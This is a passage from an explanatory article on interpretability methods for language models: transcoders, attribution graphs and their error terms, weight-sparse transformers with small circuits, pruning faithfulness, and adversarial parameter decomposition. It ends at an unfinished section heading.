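Even for a one-layer model, a list of all the useful connections is too long to read. For larger models, researchers at Anthropic have mostly traced only the connections that matter for one prompt, after replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders.

### How a transcoder learns to imitate a layer

To train a transcoder, researchers run the full model on a large amount of text and record an MLP layer's input and output at every token. The transcoder's encoder turns the input into activities for many features. Its decoder then adds up one fixed vector per active feature, scaled by that feature's activity. In the simple version that *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses, training minimises

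‖transcoder output − MLP output‖² + λ × (sum of feature activities)

The first term penalises a wrong output and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The formula doesn't include the model's predictions, so it penalises an error that changes the next word no more than an equally large error that has no effect on later layers.

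Researchers using sparse autoencoders to connect features before an MLP layer with features after it have to follow the signal through all the neurons in between. Transcoder features bridge the layer, so researchers can calculate virtual weights between these features directly.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as autoencoders. But according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Google's Gemma Scope project found that transcoders did worse than autoencoders trained on MLP outputs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. This isn't very surprising, because an autoencoder receives the output it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to predict that output from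 the MLP's input.

### Writing to several layers at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. For layer ℓ,

feature activities: *a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(*E*_ℓ *x*_ℓ)

imitated MLP output: *ŷ*_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} *D*_{k→ℓ} *a*_k

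Here *x*_ℓ is the residual stream, *E*_ℓ is the encoder, and *D*_{k→ℓ} is the decoder from layer *k* to layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets activities below a threshold to zero. The team trained all the layers' features together to minimise the sum of squared errors across layers, again with a penalty on activity.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders. Models often strengthen the same signal at several layers in a row, and ordinary transcoders need a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer.

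The shorter version can also hide how the full model works. In the longer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. If the full model does the same, the shorter version leaves out part of the mechanism. The sparsity penalty probably encourages such shortcuts, since one feature that writes to six layers adds less to the count of active features than six separate ones.

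### Running the replacement model on its own

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. To run the replacement model, they replaced every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's output. The attention heads kept their original weights and computed their attention patterns from the altered residual stream.

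For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model matched the full model's top prediction on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the full model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easiest tokens, which makes the test harder, but also the full model's mistakes, which may make it easier. So the 50% can't be compared directly with the 65–78% agreement between Nguyen's n-gram rules and transformers on ordinary text. It also can't be converted to a loss or a share of pretraining compute.

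The transcoder was much more accurate at imitating individual layers. Its normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features.

Small errors in each layer can still add up to a large gap. An error in an early layer changes the input to every later one, and the transcoder was trained only on the full model's activations, which don't contain the transcoder's errors. Paulo and Belrose made Pythia 160M much worse by replacing just one layer, and Ameisen and colleagues replaced all 17 MLP layers of their research model.

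### Correcting the model for one prompt

Because of this gap, Ameisen and colleagues don't trace circuits in the replacement model as it stands. They build a corrected version for each prompt, which they call a local replacement model:

1. Run the full model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream, and its MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the cross-layer transcoder.
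3. Hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their saved values.
4. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's output.

The error terms guarantee that the output exactly matches the full model's on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is. If none of the transcoder's features were active, the error terms would contain the whole output of every MLP layer.

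The next step is to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. An edge from node *s* to node *t* has the value

edge = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The weight adds up all the direct routes from *s* to *t*, including routes through attention heads. Since step 3 fixed the attention patterns, each route multiplies the signal by a constant. A feature's total input is therefore exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches an error node stops there.

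In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributes. To test the Texas step, the team suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, which describes only the substitute.

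Complete graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, which is far too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the nodes by a factor of ten and the edges by a factor of about 500. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the parts they find interesting. The team deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

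The team also tested whether the graphs predict how removing a feature affects later features. They removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, which is fairly good.

A broader test compared how the full model and the local replacement model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. With larger transcoders, the direction of the changes became slightly less accurate, and errors in the size of the changes could become enormous. A graph may therefore be right about a feature's immediate effects but wrong about its effects several layers later.

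### Replacement and completeness scores

Since the corrected model has no gap, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of each graph depends on error nodes. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of the edges along it. They then calculate two scores:

- **Completeness score:** the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.
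- **Replacement score:** the share of total path strength that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens to the output without starting at an error node.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node. The completeness score is 80%, because 80% of the input to both the output and the feature comes from somewhere other than an error node. The replacement score is 64%, because the path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.8 × 0.8.

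Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score even if each step is equally good. In one example, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. In graphs for another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the ordinary ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. This is only a rough check because the prompts differ, but it suggests that most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage on this score comes from its shorter paths. If those paths skip steps that the full model takes, part of the advantage is misleading.

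Pruning lowers the scores because the deleted nodes count as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and pruning it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

More recent changes to the transcoder have brought small gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) fixes the total number of active features per token across all layers, instead of fixing the number in each layer separately. With 360 active features per token, this raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008 on 100 prompts.

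Both scores use a loose standard for what counts as explained. A feature counts in full even if nobody knows what it represents, and features are easy to mislabel. When Ameisen and colleagues checked features for two-digit addition against all 10,000 possible sums, they found many mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The scores also count information that moves through attention heads as explained, although the graph doesn't show why the heads attended where they did.

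### Why most graphs aren't satisfying

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This was their own judgement rather than a measured success rate, and they said it was hard to quantify. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and they said even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

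Attention was a major reason for the method's failures. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head can find the earlier "Aunt" and copy "Sally". The graph shows a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that made the head attend to "Sally". The 2021 methods for small attention-only models could explain that match, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a step backwards in this case.

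A similar problem arose with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. Haiku chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because a feature for tokens after "(b)" was active on that option. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In further experiments, the team found three features that seemed to mark correct answers and affected the choice, but they still had to guess at much of the mechanism.

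Other graphs failed because the error nodes hid the important steps. One prompt, written in a mixture of scrambled words and random capital letters, asked for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

A graph can also leave out a feature whose inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. The team found them by comparing the question about Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this method works only if the researcher already suspects what is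 missing.

Even the active features may be too specific to give a useful explanation. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder can lower the reconstruction error while making it harder to find a mechanism that applies to more than a few prompts.

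### Replacing attention as well

Replacing the attention layers would remove the largest unexplained part of these graphs. Anthropic tried this in 2025, but reported in an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread that the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers thought the most likely reason was poorly optimised training. The substitute was complicated and hard to scale to large numbers of heads, and they had no clear measure for choosing between versions. They turned to simpler experiments, each on one part of the problem.

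He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their substitute, Lorsa, has many more heads than the original layer but uses only a few at a time, and each head moves information along a single direction. They designed it this way because one behaviour may be spread over several of the original heads, and one head may contribute to several behaviours. With Lorsa, they found cleaner versions of known behaviours, including induction.

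OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, then combined Lorsa with transcoders to make "complete replacement models", which the page for its *Llamascopium* software dates to February 2026. People can now generate graphs from the replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B using Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. The graphs show attention units as nodes alongside transcoder features, and researchers can trace why a unit attended to a particular token. In the "Aunt Sally" example, such a graph could include the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

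These graphs can explain more than Anthropic's, but they don't show how large the performance gap is. The MLP-only version still relies on the original attention heads, so replacing them too could widen the gap even as the explanation improves. To find out, researchers would have to run both kinds of substitute together on ordinary text, without error terms or saved attention patterns, and measure the loss.

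Another approach is to simplify the original attention layers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continued training models of up to 7 billion parameters while penalising connections between tokens. The models kept their original loss with only about 0.4% of those connections. On a copying task, explaining 90% of the behaviour took 9 attention heads in the sparse version of GPT-2 and 61 in the ordinary one. This approach avoids the gap between an original layer and its substitute, but the further training may have changed how the model does the task, so an explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original.

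### What do the error terms contain?

Error terms may mostly contain features the transcoder hasn't learned yet. Ameisen and colleagues think this is part of the explanation, since even 30 million features may not cover every concept Haiku represents. Larger transcoders have smaller errors and better graph scores, although the gains in the scores diminish with size. The diminishing gains could mean either that the missing concepts are increasingly rare, so each new feature reduces the error by less, or that part of the error is something no number of features could capture efficiently.

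Some of the error could come from computation that doesn't suit a transcoder. Each transcoder feature writes a fixed vector to a given layer, scaled by the feature's activation. Suppose an MLP layer moves whatever is in one part of the residual stream to another part. A single matrix can do this for any content, but a transcoder needs separate features for different content. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an alternative, a sparse mixture of linear transforms, in which each active unit can apply a whole transformation instead of adding a fixed vector. If this left a much smaller error than a transcoder of similar size and sparsity, it would be good evidence that missing features weren't the main problem.

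Work on autoencoders suggests that a few unusual directions can also matter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaced activations in nine models with autoencoder reconstructions, which raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats. Restoring only the direction along which the original activations varied most removed 44% of the increase in Qwen-2.5-7B, but 1–11% in the other eight models. What the reconstructions miss may therefore differ a lot between models, and the same could be true of transcoders.

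The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. The resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the full model than one made with transcoders, despite a much higher reconstruction error. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reproduce does not affect the model's behaviour. The result shows that a large error can be fairly harmless, although the comparison somewhat favours the neurons because the linear map was trained partly to lower KL divergence, while the usual transcoder objective ignores predictions.

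Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the features depend on the training run. They trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then checked how many features closely matched one in a transcoder trained from a different random start. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 30% had a match. In those with a million, only about 2% did, and these accounted for 14% of feature activations. If many features exist only in one transcoder, we could learn little about the parts of the original model even from a graph with few error nodes, although two transcoders could still be equally valid ways of dividing up the same computation.

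## Models trained with almost all weights at zero

A transcoder may work differently from the layer it replaces, so researchers have to compare the two. Training the language model itself to be interpretable avoids this problem. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing almost all of a transformer's weights to be zero.

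In an ordinary transformer, which Gao and colleagues call dense, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from every dimension of the residual stream. Such a model can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons without penalty. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. The researchers hoped that limiting connections in this way would discourage superposition.

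### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, or channels. All were trained on Python code generated by versions of GPT-4. At each training step, the optimiser updates every weight as usual, and the procedure then sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update is large enough. Training starts with a dense model, and the share of weights kept usually falls steadily over the first half of the run, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

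Gao and colleagues added one dense part to the model, a bigram table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. It stores common token pairs so that the sparse weights don't have to, and people can read it as easily as a table of counts.

### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

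The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True".

Circuits in these models are defined in much finer detail than the circuits of whole attention heads that researchers find in ordinary models. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A single neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

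The team's pruning method finds a circuit by learning an on/off switch for every node, minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. The team looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

This test is harder than the one for the John-and-Mary circuit, which kept every MLP layer running and took its averages from sentences with the same template. But the team made it somewhat easier by fitting a scale and a shift to the final logits, because pruned models tended to be badly calibrated, and they weren't sure that this was principled.

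They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on general code. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average at every target task loss. Some of this difference is probably due to measuring circuit size in edges. Ten neurons that read from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but would have far fewer in a sparse one because most of those weights would be zero. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

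### Closing a quotation

The simplest circuit handles the quotation marks. Suppose the code so far is print("hello. The model has to choose between a double and a single quotation mark, each followed by a closing bracket. It does this in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
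2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, which raises the score of the matching mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and OpenAI's team can say what each of them does. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that deleting these edges makes the model fail at the task, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

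The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter on other text. Gao and colleagues checked some nodes on general code. One was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero everywhere else. They picked it as a good example, though, and said that not all nodes were so clean.

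### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether a row ends with one closing square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention channel detects opening brackets. The head containing this channel attends about equally to every token so far, so it outputs the detector's average over the text, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth. A head in a later layer switches on only when this average is high enough, and then makes two closing brackets more likely.

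Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the length of the input. Suppose the detector has a value of 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. If the model works this way, it should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete sparse model, with nothing frozen, and the model made the predicted mistake. They caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability. These results are more convincing than a low task loss because the explanation predicted errors on inputs that the pruning hadn't used.

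The published diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is a simplification. Its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team left out another 59 components with 1,217 edges between them. They judged the omitted parts redundant and checked some of them. For example, one attention layer mainly seemed to strengthen the depth signal from the layer before. Deleting its contribution to that channel raised the loss on general code by 0.004 nats, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised it by only 0.0007.

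A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type from there. The team only partially understood this circuit. They had chosen all three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day.

### Two gaps and the cost of narrowing them

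Each of these circuits is a partial model of the sparse model, and the performance gap between the two is measured on a single task. Researchers can make this gap as small as they like by including more edges in the circuit. But the sparse model is much less capable than a dense model trained with the same compute, and even a perfect explanation of its circuits would not close that second gap.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. A dense model could therefore match a sparse one with 0.1% to 1% of the compute. This percentage isn't the same as pretraining compute recovered, because a sparse model trained from scratch isn't an explanation of any particular dense model.

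Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to explain, but it also raises the loss on general code, which makes the model less worth explaining. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. Training on more text also lowers the loss but usually makes the circuits larger.

Much of these models' inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the rest of the chip, but they can't make good use of nonzero weights scattered at random. Training also computes a gradient for every weight, including those set to zero. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for improvement but think these networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense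 ones.

The team also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. The team hopes to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which would help researchers find mechanisms that larger dense models might share.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the loss on general text the explained circuits cover together. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation "remain uninterpreted". Researchers could measure the share fairly simply by keeping every node that belongs to an explained circuit, freezing the others at their averages, and running the result on ordinary Python. The gap would probably be large, since three narrow choices cover very few of the tokens in a program. Researchers would need to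 account for the bigram table separately, because it would lower the loss considerably on its own.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

A small circuit with a low task loss may not work the way the full model does. To test this, Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and similar sentences about Mia with "she". A circuit of about ten nodes was enough. Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" a sentence about a woman. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers a typical probability of over 95%, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule.

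Pruning also produced wrong explanations of real behaviour. Given "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should answer "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those runs produced circuits that used only the second rule and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

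Some nodes had different meanings in the circuit and the full model. In one case, a head that attended strongly to the name in the full model attended equally to every token in the circuit. Rescaling was another problem, because pruning shrinks the residual stream and the model's final rescaling step then magnifies the contributions of the few remaining nodes. When Drori held the scale at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same task loss, though they didn't always generalise better.

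Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. So Drori's results don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong, and the successful prediction about long lists is good evidence for the bracket circuit. But the results do make the 16-fold reduction less certain, because nobody knows whether it would hold under a pruning method that rejects unfaithful circuits.

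Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, the random replacements used in causal scrubbing were a much harder test than replacement with averages. They still argue that using averages is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. Drori's results on a nonsense task suggest this is too optimistic, at least for zero ablation.

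### Bridges to an existing dense model

Circuits in a specially trained model would be more useful if they also explained an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with bridges to an existing dense model. Each bridge sits before an attention or MLP layer, and every such layer has one. Its encoder converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and its decoder converts it back.

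Training penalises errors in these conversions. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Dozens of layers would allow billions of ways to mix the two models, so the team trained only on runs with a single crossing.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks, using four-layer models. For the quotation task, they found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They calculated how it would change if a double mark became a single one, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. For the second task, they changed a channel that represented whether a line began with a word like "while" or "if". This made the dense model more likely to end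 "return True" with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

The results are preliminary, and the team chose both channels by hand. The results show that a channel in one model corresponds to something that affects the other, but the dense model might still compute it differently. The two kinds of model also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts, which is some broader evidence that they are similar.

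If bridges worked well, the sparse model would become a replacement model for the dense one, and the gap in general capability between them would measure how much of the dense model remained unexplained. A replacement for a frontier model would be far too expensive to train, so Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

### Does each remaining weight have a meaning?

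Circuits explain what a weight does in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has an explanation that holds across all of a model's text. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the predictions most, and gave the passages containing them to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One successful rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

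They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss with the weight present only where the rule is true. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 nats, and restoring it under the rule reduces the rise to 0.00004, recovery is 90%. They also restored the weight only where the rule was false, which should recover very little. A rule passed if recovery was at least 75% where it was true and at most 25% where it was false, and if it applied to no more than half of all tokens.

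Passing on one piece of new text could be luck, so the stricter test used ten.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. In the abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match either column. The rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

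Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the stricter test. Some results added detail about what the neurons seemed to do. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

A weight that passes is only partly explained, because its rule predicts when the weight matters but not what it contributes. Some weights may fail because a short function that looks at nearby tokens can't express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person". The study also restored one weight at a time. Making every weight follow its own rule at once would produce a partial model with a measurable gap, and small errors in thousands of rules could add up.

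### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Limiting the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections may be much more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, only eight of them active on any token. A language model described 100 of these neurons, then used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that had the same loss but MLP layers an eighth as wide. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across 35 models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required MLP layers only about 2.3 times wider to keep the loss the same.

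The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons in a test on 15 prompts. Fourteen of them kept at least 95% of the full model's probability for its prediction. But each circuit explains only one prediction, while the OpenAI circuits cover a whole task. The circuits in this test also consist entirely of MLP neurons, so they don't explain what the attention heads do.

Other researchers have made an existing model's weights sparse. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximated each of GPT-2 small's 48 attention and MLP weight matrices as the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so these units can serve as the parts of a circuit. The approximation errors added up across layers and gave the model a loss of 3.90 nats. Adjusting the nonzero values,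 without adding any connections, reduced the loss to 3.44.

A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, had a loss of 3.45. Training it took 2.9 billion tokens, while the decomposition took 21 million on top of GPT-2's original training. On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two methods were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its score or even improved it, so the circuit had missed what the model relied on. About a third of the weights in this comparison were nonzero, so the results don't show how the methods would compare when only 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, as in OpenAI's sparsest models.

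## Splitting a whole network's weights into small pieces

Parameter decomposition divides an ordinary model's weights into simpler matrices that add up to the originals, without needing a transcoder's substitute layers or a specially trained sparse model. The most complete attempt on a language model is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Braun and colleagues used to build their partial model in May 2026. VPD splits the attention layers, which Anthropic's transcoder graphs left whole, as well as the MLP layers.

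### Rank-one pieces

VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of pieces plus a remainder:

*W* = Σ *U_c V_c*ᵀ + Δ

Each product *U_c V_c*ᵀ is a rank-one matrix, which measures how far its input points along one direction, *V_c*, and outputs that amount of another direction, *U_c*. For example, a piece might detect whether a word refers to a woman and output a signal that makes "her" more likely. The remainder Δ is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.

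A matrix can easily be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, but it is hard to find pieces that each perform a single computation. VPD allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so that each of the computations overlapping in superposition can have its own piece. A piece of an attention matrix can also span several heads.

Two methods from 2025 introduced most of these ideas. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components needed a thousand times the model's memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition used rank-one pieces instead and tested them by random removal. It used fewer computing resources, was less sensitive to its training settings and was better at recovering known mechanisms in toy models. When its developers tried it on language models, they found that random removal could miss combinations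 of pieces that did a lot of damage when removed together.

### Deciding which pieces matter

VPD trains a second network alongside the pieces. This network reads the full model's activations and gives every piece a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 0 means that removing the piece should make no difference to the output, and 1 means that the piece must stay fully on. In a test run, the piece's strength is

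*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, one with an importance of 0 can run at any strength, and one with an importance of 0.3 can run at any strength from 30% up. The output should stay almost the same for every combination of *r* values.

This is much stricter than removing all the unneeded pieces together. Suppose one piece raises a token's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the prediction unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD should count both as needed.

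The stricter rule also excludes decompositions that are only lookup tables. Without it, someone could invent a separate piece for every training text, choose it to reproduce the full model's output on that text, and switch on only that piece. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the pieces would have no relation to how the model works. Under the stricter rule, the pieces for other texts can also be on, and they would disrupt the output, so the reconstruction would fail.

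Braun and colleagues hope that explanations which pass this test can be added together. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one text and another set does so for a second text, a model with both sets switched on should handle both texts. Circuits for single tasks are not guaranteed to combine in this way.

Nobody can test every combination, so VPD uses random values of *r* together with values from an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts *r* to do as much harm as possible. The training loss has five terms:

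*L* = ½ *L*_adversarial + ½ *L*_random + β₁ *L*_importance + β₂ *L*_frequency + β₃ *L*_remainder

| Term | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *L*_adversarial | KL(full model, masked model), with *r* chosen to make it large | Survive harmful removals |
| *L*_random | KL(full model, masked model), with random *r* | Survive typical removals |
| *L*_importance | Σ *g^p*, averaged over tokens | Need few pieces per token |
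| *L*_frequency | Σ *g^p* × log₂(1 + *N*), averaged over tokens | Split up pieces that do several jobs |
| *L*_remainder | Average squared entry of Δ | Make the pieces add up to the original weights |

The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01 to the penalty at the start but about 0.4 by the end, which favours setting unneeded pieces to exactly zero.

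In the frequency term, *N* is the piece's total *g^p* over the batch. Suppose one piece does two unrelated jobs and is fully needed on 512 tokens. Its penalty, before averaging, is 512 × log₂ 513, or about 4,600. Two pieces that each do one of the jobs on 256 tokens have a combined penalty of about 4,100, so splitting the piece lowers the loss. The team added this term because some pieces seemed to do one job when their input was positive and another when it was negative.

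The network that assigns the importances is a weak point. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. It also needs the full model's activations, so the partial model can't run until the full model has run. In principle, it only predicts the results of removal experiments, which a researcher could run directly. But someone who understood every piece would still need a separate explanation of when each one matters.

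### About 10,000 pieces

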